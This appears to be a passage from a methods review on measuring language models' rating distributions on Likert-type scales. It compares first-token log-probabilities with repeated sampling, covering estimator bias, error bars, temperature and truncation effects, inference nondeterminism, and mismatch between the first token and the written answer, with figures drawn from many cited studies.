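Divergences err upwards. Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies, so it inherits their biases, as *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) works out for word frequencies. When two samples of size $n$ come from the same distribution, the true divergence is 0, but the expected estimate is about

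$$\frac{K-1}{4n}\ \text{nats}$$

For $K = 5$ and $n = 10$, this bias is 0.10 nats, or 0.14 bits (the unit with logarithms to base 2). The exact average for the example distribution is 0.15 bits. In the earlier illustration, a model that moved 30% of its answers from 4 to 5 had a divergence of 0.17 bits from a group that always answered 4. Two runs of the same model with ten samples each would seem to differ almost as much. If one of the two distributions is exact because it comes from log-probabilities, the bias is about half as large.

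Wasserstein distance has the same problem because it adds up absolute differences, which can't cancel. On average, a sample of ten answers from the example distribution is 0.31 rating points away from that distribution. This is about the same as the distance of 0.3 produced earlier by moving 30% of the answers from 4 to 5.

If a study calculates such a divergence for each of 100 questions and averages the results, the average will be very stable but still 0.15 bits too high. Sampling each model twice and comparing the two samples gives a baseline for judging the difference between models. Pooling all the answers before calculating the divergence reduces the bias a hundredfold, but it no longer measures differences on individual questions, so two models with opposite views on every question can have identical pooled distributions.

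### Means over many questions

For the mean rating over a set of questions, ten samples or fewer can be enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts. Suppose there are $m$ questions with $n$ answers each. If $V_b$ is the variance of the true means between questions and $V_w$ is the average variance of the answers to a single question, then

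$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{m}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{n}\right)$$

More samples per question reduce only the second term. Suppose 100 questions have true means with a variance of 0.64, and their answers vary as in the example distribution ($V_w = 0.82$). The error is 0.121 with one answer per question, 0.085 with ten, and 0.081 with a hundred. Variation between questions soon accounts for most of the error, so new questions become a better use of the budget. Spreading 1,000 requests over 200 questions instead of 100 reduces the error from 0.085 to 0.063.

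Miller also warns against treating all the answers as independent. In this example, doing so would give an error of 0.038, less than half the correct figure, because ten answers to one question do not provide information about ten questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a larger population. If only the items on a fixed questionnaire are of interest, the between-question term disappears. The error for 100 items with ten samples each then falls to 0.029, and more samples keep reducing it.

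Miller's argument for stopping early applies to the score of a single model, but extra samples are often worthwhile when measuring the difference between two similar models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, taking the difference between the two models on each question. Because models tend to get the same questions wrong, much of the variation between questions cancels, and the noise from sampling answers was typically larger than the variation that remained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers together reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Wang measured accuracy, however, and rating scales may have a different mix of the two kinds of noise.

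### Intervals, smoothing and bias correction

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when there are few samples. If a rating never appears, its estimated standard error is 0, so the interval has zero width, as if the probability were known to be exactly 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated right-or-wrong data with 3 to 100 observations. Even with 100 observations, the usual interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval performed well at every sample size. The share of a single rating is the same kind of quantity as the share of right answers, since each answer either is that rating or isn't.

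With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model's ten answers contain no 1s, one 2, one 3, six 4s and two 5s. The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 28% for the probability of rating 1, 2% to 40% for rating 2, and 31% to 83% for rating 4. The usual normal-approximation formula would give rating 2 a lower limit of −9%.

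Smoothing deals with the zeros themselves. It adds a small constant $\alpha$ to every count:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{c_k + \alpha}{n + K\alpha}$$

In Bayesian terms, this is the average of the distributions compatible with the data, starting from a Dirichlet prior, a standard description of uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Hariri and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$, which treats all distributions as equally plausible beforehand, and give closed formulas for the mean and its uncertainty. The effect on those ten answers depends heavily on the constant:

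| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | 0% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 3.90 | 1.09 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 1.8% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 3.82 | 1.20 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 4.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 3.72 | 1.30 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 3.60 | 1.40 |
| True distribution | 2% | 8% | 15% | 55% | 20% | 3.83 | 1.22 |

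With $\alpha = 1$ on a five-point scale, the prior has the same effect as adding one extra answer at each point. At $n = 10$ it lowers the mean by 0.28 on average for this distribution, which is about as large as the sampling error. It also makes any two distributions more alike, which can hide a real difference. Hariri and colleagues prove that with $\alpha = 1$ and equal numbers of samples, smoothing doesn't change the ranking of models by their means. The ranking can change when sample sizes differ, because a raw mean of 4.5 becomes 4.0 with ten samples but 4.43 with a hundred. Smoothing is most useful when a zero would break a calculation, such as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a smaller $\alpha$ distorts the estimate less.

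The Miller-Madow method corrects the entropy estimate by adding back the approximate bias, $(K-1)/2n$. This raises the average estimate in the example from 1.01 to 1.21 nats, close to the true 1.22. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applied the correction to sets of five free-form answers. The number of possible answers was unknown, so it used the number of different answers observed as $K$. On a Likert scale $K$ is known, and *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) notes that the original correction uses the known number. The observed number is often too low. Ten samples from the example distribution contain 3.4 different ratings on average, and using that number would leave the average estimate about 0.09 nats too low. Using the full $K$ can overcorrect when a model never uses part of the scale. If the model always answers 4, for example, its entropy is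 0, but the corrected estimate from ten samples is 0.2 nats.

The correction fails when there are few samples relative to the number of options. On a 0–100 scale with ten samples, it adds 5 nats, which is more than the largest possible entropy, 4.6 nats. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied a correction of the same type to mutual information, a measure of dependence that can't be negative, and obtained values as low as −3.2 bits. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes an estimator for small samples, notes that unbiased estimators of entropy don't exist in general. Merging neighbouring ratings or drawing more samples is safer on long scales.

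### Spending more samples on the uncertain questions

If a model rates one item 4 every time but spreads its ratings of another over the whole scale, sampling both equally wastes requests on the first. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose giving the next request to the item with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, the variance of its ratings divided by the number of ratings so far. The final number of ratings per item is proportional to its variance, so every item ends up with the same standard error. Because the variances are unknown at first, the method starts by collecting an equal number of ratings per item, then estimates each variance and adjusts the estimate upward as a precaution.

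Saha and colleagues tested adaptive allocation on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of model responses. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rated each pair 30 times on each of four qualities, and the test simulated requests by drawing from those ratings. The starting phase used about 20 ratings per pair. For GPT-4.1 nano's ratings of helpfulness, the largest error on any pair's mean after 50,000 requests was 0.413 with equal distribution and 0.265 with adaptive allocation. Equal distribution still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000 requests. Saha and colleagues conclude that adaptive allocation saves about half the requests, but 50,000 adaptive requests did better than 100,000 equally distributed ones in four of the eight combinations of model and quality and worse in the other four. When the starting phase used about 11 ratings per pair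 instead of 20, the advantage of adaptive allocation had almost vanished by 50,000 requests.

Allocating samples in proportion to each item's variance minimises the largest error on any item. It leaves the average squared error the same as under equal allocation, because the gains on the variable items cancel the losses on the stable ones. To minimise the average squared error instead, samples should be allocated in proportion to each item's standard deviation. This follows from a more general result in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). For two items with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.4 and a budget of 100 samples, a 90 to 10 split minimises the largest error, and a 75 to 25 split minimises the average squared error.

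On a rating scale, repeated answers can all be identical even when the model's distribution has some spread. If a model answers 4 in 95% of cases and 1 in the other 5%, 20 samples will all be 4 about 36% of the time, giving an estimated variance of 0. Saha and colleagues adjust their estimates by multiplying them, so a zero stays zero, the item gets no further samples, and its estimated mean stays at 4 instead of 3.85. Their theory assumes normally distributed scores, for which exact ties don't occur. Lee and colleagues deal with bounded scores by adding a fixed margin to each estimated standard deviation, so items with identical answers can still get more samples.

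### Settings that change what the samples estimate

Taking more samples doesn't correct for a temperature other than 1 or for top-p truncation. The recommended settings for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, followed in their experiments, are a temperature of 0.6, a top-p threshold of 0.95 and sampling from the 20 likeliest tokens only. The last of these has no effect on a five-point scale if the ratings hold nearly all the probability. The other two change the example distribution as follows, if the software applies the temperature before the threshold:

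| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 2.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 3.83 | 0.91 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 8.2% | 15.3% | 56.1% | 20.4% | 3.89 | 0.82 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 0.3% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 74.4% | 13.8% | 3.98 | 0.61 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 76.9% | 14.3% | 4.05 | 0.48 |

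In the last row, all disagreement has disappeared. Running each model at its default settings, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did with six models, can therefore make a difference in defaults look like a difference in opinions.

Results settle with fewer samples at a low temperature. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* found 20 outputs per prompt enough for its averages to converge, but it used a temperature of 0.2. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1, so repeated answers no longer vary. But the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more answers per question can't reduce it.

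Correcting for temperature is exact with log-probabilities but less reliable with sampled shares, because a rating that never appeared in the sample stays at zero after the correction. At temperature 0.5, rating 1 in the example appears about once in 930 answers.

Asking for several ratings within one conversation also changes what the shares measure. Each answer then depends on the earlier ones, so the shares describe how the model continues a list of its own answers, not the probability of its first answer. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions in 30 separate requests and in 30 turns of one conversation, shuffling the options each time. On questions about preferences, GPT-4o's most frequent answer in the separate requests had an average share of 89% there and 68% in the conversation. On questions that asked for a random choice, the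 share fell from 77% to 29%. Vo and colleagues interpret an answer that stays frequent in the conversation as a real preference and one that becomes less frequent as a bias.

The usual error formulas also fail for such answers because the answers are correlated. Positive correlation makes the true error of a mean larger than $\mathrm{SD}/\sqrt n$, and negative correlation makes it smaller. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw digits at random while showing it all its previous draws. The digits were close to evenly distributed, but the model tended to move away from its recent choices. When it saw only the latest draw, successive answers were strongly correlated. Requesting a whole batch in one response has similar effects. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) reports that batches from Llama 3.1 8B were highly autocorrelated, meaning that each value depended on those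 before it.

Separate requests did poorly in several of these experiments, but by a standard that does not apply to ratings. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions named in the prompt, with 1,000 samples for each. With separate requests, ten of the models matched none of the distributions, while batches did somewhat better. A request for a rating names no target distribution, and the aim is to measure the model's own distribution, however lopsided. Zhao and colleagues treat separate requests as independent draws from a fixed distribution, with sampling noise that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The remaining error in their experiment was the gap between the model's distribution and the one they had asked for.

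## Experiments that measure the same model both ways

Samway and colleagues assumed that one method can replace the other. This assumption can be checked against several studies that applied both methods to the same model. Three of them, from 2025 and 2026, found that the two methods agreed closely, one on the spread of the ratings, one on the means and one on whole distributions. Two older studies are harder to interpret because they compared each method with human labels instead of with the other method.

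### Moral ratings at several temperatures

Costa and colleagues had 15 models play 100 characters, such as "an aspiring Urdu poet from India", and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in each role. Fifteen of its 30 scored questions ask how relevant a consideration is when deciding whether something is right or wrong, and the other 15 ask how much the respondent agrees with a moral statement. Ratings run from 0 to 5. The researchers put one question in each request and told the model to give the rating first and then explain it, so the rating should be the first token.

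Let $\mu_{pq}$ and $\sigma_{pq}$ be the mean and standard deviation of a model's ratings when it plays persona $p$ and answers question $q$. The study's two measures are

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \quad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{100 \times 30}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_q \mathrm{SD}_p(\mu_{pq})$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_p$ is the standard deviation across personas. Moral robustness, $R$, is high when a model keeps giving the same rating in the same role. Moral susceptibility, $S$, is high when its mean rating changes a lot from one role to another. A model can score high on both, for instance by always answering 5 as one character and always answering 1 as another.

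Costa and colleagues calculated both measures from log-probabilities for five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano), using the temperature formula to draw a curve for each model. To check the curves, they sampled 50 answers per persona and question from the smallest model in each series at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. They report that the sampled points agreed well with the curves.

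With 50 answers to each of up to 3,000 combinations of persona and question, the averages have very little sampling error, so the check should have revealed a consistent difference in spread between the methods. But because both measures are averages, errors in opposite directions on different questions could cancel. The paper also gives no figure for the remaining gap.

The comparison also leaves out the cases where the methods are most likely to disagree. Some models began their answers with words such as "As a" despite the instruction to begin with a digit. The log-probability method still produces a distribution in such cases. Costa and colleagues dropped a persona from a model's results if any question still had no valid rating after repeated attempts, and they used the same personas for the curves and the sampled points. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to personas for which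 the model eventually gave a valid rating on every question.

The cap of 20 reported tokens had almost no effect on robustness or susceptibility. Giving digits missing from the reported tokens a probability of practically zero, instead of the smallest reported probability, changed robustness by less than 0.0037 and susceptibility by less than 0.000031 for GPT-4.1 Nano, the most affected model, at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3.

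### What a temperature of 0.1 measures

The main benchmark sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.1. Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.009 rating points. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04.

A temperature of 0.1 raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling. Any rating with less than 63% of the top rating's probability then appears in under 1% of answers. What remains of the spread comes almost entirely from questions on which two ratings are nearly tied. Suppose one model splits its answers 55 to 45 between two neighbouring ratings and another splits them 80 to 20:

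| Temperature | SD, 55/45 split | SD, 80/20 split | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.400 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.485 | 0.171 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.323 | 0.001 | 331 |

At temperature 1, the two models are about equally variable. At 0.1, one still varies and the other practically never does. The 33-fold range in robustness therefore applies to temperature 0.1 and could be much narrower at temperature 1. Costa and colleagues' curves for the OpenAI models move further apart as the temperature falls. They defend using 0.1 partly by arguing that these curves never cross, so the ranking doesn't depend on the temperature. However, the curves stop at 0.3 and cover only one provider. The evidence for the Claude models' lead comes only from repeated sampling.

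Ten answers also tend to underestimate the small spread that remains. If a model gives a neighbouring rating 1% of the time, the true standard deviation is 0.10, but ten answers will all be identical 90% of the time, and the estimated standard deviation averages only 0.03. Low-temperature sampling therefore tends to overstate robustness, a problem that log-probabilities avoid. Susceptibility is less affected because susceptibility depends on means, which ten samples estimate well when the answers barely vary.

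### Means and whole distributions at temperature 1

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared mean scores from the two methods at the temperature where they should agree without rescaling. The 25 models rated, on a five-point scale, how well 240 statements about typical chatbot behaviour described them, such as giving more background than the user requested. They also chose among four options in each of 60 scenarios. Each model answered each item 30 times in separate conversations. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, also returned log-probabilities. For these seven, the scores from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.999.

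This correlation is about as high as sampling error allows. If the true item means had a variance of 1 and repeated answers to an item had a standard deviation of 0.5, then 30 runs would limit the correlation to about 0.996 even if the two methods agreed perfectly. The observed correlation suggests that most answers varied less than that. However, the correlation would still be 1 if one method put every score exactly half a point higher than the other. It also doesn't measure the spread of the answers.

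Two details of this study make the agreement more informative. First, the models had to answer in JSON, so the rating came after a few characters of fixed text, which causes no problem as long as every answer starts the same way. Second, two of the seven models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the methods can differ when a model does this. If the 0.999 is an average over the seven models, none of them can have been below about 0.99. A model's reasoning may rarely change its rating on short questions about its own habits, but the effect could be different for harder judgements.

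Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* by comparing whole distributions question by question. They gave four open-weight models (GLM-4-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B) short demographic profiles and asked them to answer World Values Survey questions as people with those profiles. The models had to reply with a single option letter, and three example questions, such as "What is 1+1?", showed them the format. One estimate of the distribution came from the probabilities of the option letters as first tokens, and the other came from 100 answers sampled at temperature 1.

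The study scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The median similarity over all questions was 0.996 and the mean was 0.980, with averages for individual models ranging from 0.960 to 0.992. The study's main set of questions has 4.8 options on average, and with 100 answers each, sampling error alone would produce an average divergence of at most about 0.007. The median divergence of 0.004 is within that margin, but the mean of 0.020 exceeds it, so the methods must have differed on a minority of questions for some other reason. Jian and colleagues don't identify the cause, but one possibility is answers that begin with something other than a letter.

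Even so, the two methods differ much less from each other than the models differ from people. The same four models' average divergence from the real survey answers ranged from 0.26 to 0.46, at least 13 times the average divergence between the methods. Jian and colleagues limit their conclusion to questions with fixed options.

### Earlier comparisons with human labels

*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) tested both methods on tasks where people disagree. In most of them, the model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The ChaosNLI dataset supplies 100 human labels for each item. Nine models chose a numbered option at temperature 1, on 100 random items from each of three parts of the dataset. The log-probability method used the five most likely tokens from one request. Repeated sampling used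 100 answers according to the description of the method, but 500 according to the main results.

For eight of the nine models, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human labels differed by at most 0.018 between the two methods. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, scored 0.330 with log-probabilities and 0.334 with sampling. The exception was Stable Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, which scored 0.328 with log-probabilities and 0.504 with sampling.

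Two methods can be equally far from the human answers and still disagree with each other. If people split evenly between two options, for example, a 90 to 10 split and a 10 to 90 split are equally far from theirs. Something similar seems to have happened with the 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML-Max. Its distance from the human labels was 0.273 with log-probabilities and 0.280 with sampling, but its most likely label was correct on 72% of items with log-probabilities and 62% with sampling. Lee, An and Thorne randomised the order of the options. If they reshuffled it for every sampled answer, sampling averaged over several orders while the single log-probability request used just one, so the two methods did not measure the same prompt.

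Stable Vicuna's result may instead come from how the paper's two formulas treat unusable answers. The sampling formula divides by all answers, whereas the log-probability formula divides by the total for valid options only, so a model that often writes something unusable would do worse under sampling. The paper doesn't report how often Stable Vicuna did this, so this explanation is a guess.

Lee, An and Thorne then chose whichever method gave better results for each model. That makes sense when the goal is to predict human labels, but a method that brings a model's answers closer to people's may do so by measuring the model less accurately.

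Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, used a similar design with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model answered yes or no to whether a text was hateful, abusive or offensive, for 101 texts from each of three datasets. Each dataset has several human labels per text. Pavlovic and Poesio sent every prompt ten times at temperatures of almost 0, 0.8 and 2. They counted the valid answers for one estimate and averaged the ten sets of token probabilities for the other. The average Jensen-Shannon divergences from the human labels were:

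| Dataset | Method | Temperature near 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | Sampling | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | Log-probabilities | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse) | Sampling | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Log-probabilities | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MD-Agreement (offensiveness) | Sampling | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| | Log-probabilities | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two methods give nearly equal results. But on the first two datasets, temperatures of 0 and 2 also give nearly equal results, although they should produce different distributions, so the measure couldn't detect a modest disagreement between the methods either. MD-Agreement is more informative because its annotators disagreed more often. On that dataset, higher temperatures brought the sampled answers closer to people's answers, while the log-probability results stayed the same.

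That stability suggests that the interface calculated log-probabilities before applying the temperature. Otherwise, the token probabilities at a temperature near 0 would have been almost exactly 0 or 1, and the log-probability results would have changed along with the sampled ones. The contrast is clearer in cross-entropy, another measure in the study. On HS-Brexit, cross-entropy for sampled answers rose from 0.25 at the lowest temperature to 0.52 at the highest, but for log-probabilities it stayed between 0.40 and 0.42.

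This is an inference, since Pavlovic and Poesio don't discuss whether the log-probabilities include the temperature. Costa and colleagues' check supports the inference if their log-probabilities came from requests at the benchmark's temperature of 0.1, because values that already included that temperature would have put the curves far from the sampled points. Other providers and newer OpenAI models may handle temperature differently, so it is still worth sending one prompt at two temperatures and comparing the log-probabilities.

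### Why identical requests return different log-probabilities

Pavlovic and Poesio averaged ten sets of log-probabilities because the values changed from one request to the next. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example from a task in which ChatGPT scored research from 1* to 4*. The probabilities of 3* and 4* were 90% and 10% in one request, and 82% and 18% in another with the same prompt.

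Part of the variation came from the text before the score, because only the first reply opened with bold formatting. The probabilities seemed to change most when the wording of the replies differed, but they sometimes changed even when two replies were identical.

Rounding can explain those cases. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model's calculations contain many long sums. To save time, providers process requests from several users in one batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size changes how the software splits up these sums. A user who repeats a prompt can therefore get different values depending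 on how busy the service is.

Willison (2025) writes that he, like many others, had blamed nondeterminism on rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines identified varying batch sizes as the main cause in "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", published in September 2025 on the company's blog, *Connectionism*. They rewrote the affected operations so the results no longer depend on the batch. LMSYS built on that work in SGLang, its software for running models, so researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid the problem.

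Rounding affects a rating's probability more when the competing ratings are close in probability. If rounding changes the gap between the logits of two ratings by a small amount $\delta$, the probability $p$ of one of them changes by about $p(1-p)\delta$. A change of 0.1 in the gap would move a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, but a probability of 2% only to about 2.2%.

Averaging the probabilities (not their logarithms) from several requests is worthwhile when they vary between requests by more than the error a study can accept. Repeating a handful of prompts five or ten times is enough to check this. Even an unstable log-probability is usually much more precise than a few sampled answers. For example, if the reported probability of a rating averages 86% and has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between requests, matching the precision of one request would take about 75 sampled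 answers. Averaging ten requests would reduce the error to 1.3 points.

Averaging the probabilities over many requests matters more when the text before the rating varies, because each request gives only the probabilities that follow one version of that text. Only the average approaches the shares that repeated sampling would find. Averaging can't correct an error that is the same in every request, such as a missing token form or a preference for the first option.

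Repeated sampling needs no adjustment for slight differences in the distribution from one request to the next. The share of answers at each rating estimates that rating's average probability across requests, and the usual standard errors still apply as long as the requests are independent.

### From ratings to behaviour

Agreement between the methods supports using either one to measure how a model answers a particular prompt. It doesn't show that the ratings describe what the model does outside the questionnaire, or that the model would answer similarly if the prompt changed. In Costa and colleagues' study, giving the model a different character typically changed its mean rating by 0.7 to 1 point on a six-point scale, far more than any difference between the methods.

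Contreras tested that second step by grouping the self-descriptions into five traits, such as caution and wordiness, and then collecting 2,500 replies from the 25 models to ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same traits. The average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings of its behaviour was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

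The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with a separate set from three AI judges, so the replies did contain consistent differences between models. Noise in the human ratings therefore doesn't explain the result. People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, and its correlation with the self-descriptions was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the human raters rated it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but its interval also included zero.

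Contreras also replaced the five-point statements with scenarios about the same tendencies and had each model choose the reply it would be most likely to give. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The correlation between log-probabilities and repeated sampling on the same answers was 0.999.

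## Experiments that compare the rating token with the written answer

The log-probability method and repeated sampling agreed closely when the prompt made the model start with its rating or put it at a fixed place in a short JSON answer. But chat models may open with "Sure" or "As an AI", or refuse to give a rating. The first-token probabilities of the ratings then describe an answer that the model was unlikely to write.

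### How the first token can mislead

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked chat models how American universities compare with those of other developed nations and told them to give only a single letter. One reply began "Sure! Based on the information provided in the question" before giving the answer C, above average. The first-token method reads the letter probabilities at the position of "Sure", where the most likely token was not an answer letter. Renormalising over the answer letters still produces a top letter, but it may not match the written answer. In the paper's main illustration, the first-token probabilities favoured C, but the written answer was A.

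These probabilities can be very small. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. If the most likely first token is not a rating, all the ratings must share the remaining probability. A rating can therefore be among the reported tokens and still be very unlikely. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, found that GPT-4o's answer labels were consistently among the 20 most likely tokens, but that alone doesn't establish that the model would start its answer with one.

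The leftover mass limits how far the two readings can differ. As before, $M$ is the total probability of the rating tokens and $\tilde p_k$ the renormalised probability of rating $k$. Let $r_k$ be the share of replies giving rating $k$ among those that open in some other way, with refusals as an extra category. If every reply that opens with a rating token means that rating, the written answers have the distribution

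$$w_k = M\,\tilde p_k + (1-M)\,r_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_k - \tilde p_k = (1-M)(r_k - \tilde p_k)$$

No rating's share can be wrong by more than $1-M$ if all replies eventually give a rating. In the earlier example, the mean was 3.83 and the leftover mass was 0.05. Even if every reply that didn't open with a rating ended in a 1, the written answers would have a mean of 3.69. If the rating tokens had the same mean but a total probability of only 0.038, the written mean could be anywhere from 1.11 to 4.96.

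The condition about meaning can also fail. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which opens with a valid letter but uses it as an article. This is less likely on rating scales because digits rarely open English sentences, though a reply such as "1 is too harsh, so 2" would cause the same error. The error can occur even when $M$ is high, but researchers can check for it by reading some complete replies.

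### Mismatch in the chat models of 2023 and 2024

Wang and colleagues measured how often the most probable option letter at the first token differed from the option chosen in the written answer. They used 414 questions on public issues from Pew Research Center surveys and six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model answered each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies extracted the choice from the written answer.

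The mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for Llama 2 7B to 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explain much of this difference, since the 7B model refused up to 51.4% of the time and the 70B model less than 10%. However, a considerable share of mismatches did not involve refusals, so even a reliable refusal detector would have missed them.

For every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, mismatch between the first token and the written answer fell as the instructions became stricter. The mildest prompt asked the model to select one option, a stricter one asked for only a single letter, and the strictest told it to start its answer with a single letter. Adding a sample question with the answer "C" increased mismatch in five of the six models. With the sample question, the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction, while the written answers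 were spread more evenly.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma 7B and used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models began with a space, so the researchers also tried reading the letter at the third or second token. This made the results slightly more stable under changes to the question, but still less stable than the written answers. The two papers together give these figures for MMLU, all with the instruction to give only a single letter:

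| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

Average scores can hide most of the disagreement between the two readings. Llama 2 7B's readings disagreed on half the questions, but their accuracy differed by only six points, because replacing one wrong answer with another, or with a refusal, leaves accuracy unchanged. Survey questions have no right answer, but a researcher who compares only mean ratings could miss disagreement in the same way.

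Two features of the opinion experiment limit what it implies for Likert scales. It shuffled the options of ordered scales, so "somewhat favorable" might appear next to "very unfavorable", which could make a question harder to answer consistently. Its mismatch rate also compares only top choices, so it can miss large differences between two distributions or count nearly identical ones as a mismatch.

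Label probabilities were sometimes more accurate than written answers. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, scored four models in five ways on questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language. Label probabilities gave the best results for three models, while freely written answers did slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

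### Newer models

Cappelletti and colleagues found that the gap persisted in later open-weight models. They counted how often the most likely first token, out of the model's whole vocabulary, was a valid answer label. On MMLU, this happened for 86% of questions with Qwen 2 7B, 28% with Mistral Nemo 12B, 11% with Phi-4 14B and 9.5% with Llama 3.1 8B. Yet when only the four answer letters were compared, Llama's most likely letter was correct on 63% of the questions. The letters' probabilities were therefore informative about Llama's knowledge, even though they were small and did not describe how it would reply.

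The same Llama model behaved quite differently when the prompt asked for a number. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rate general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs" on seven questions, including how acceptable each statement was, from −3 to +3. Nearly all the probability fell on valid ratings for every question and every model, including Llama 3.1 8B. Whether a model's first token is usable can therefore depend on the prompt.

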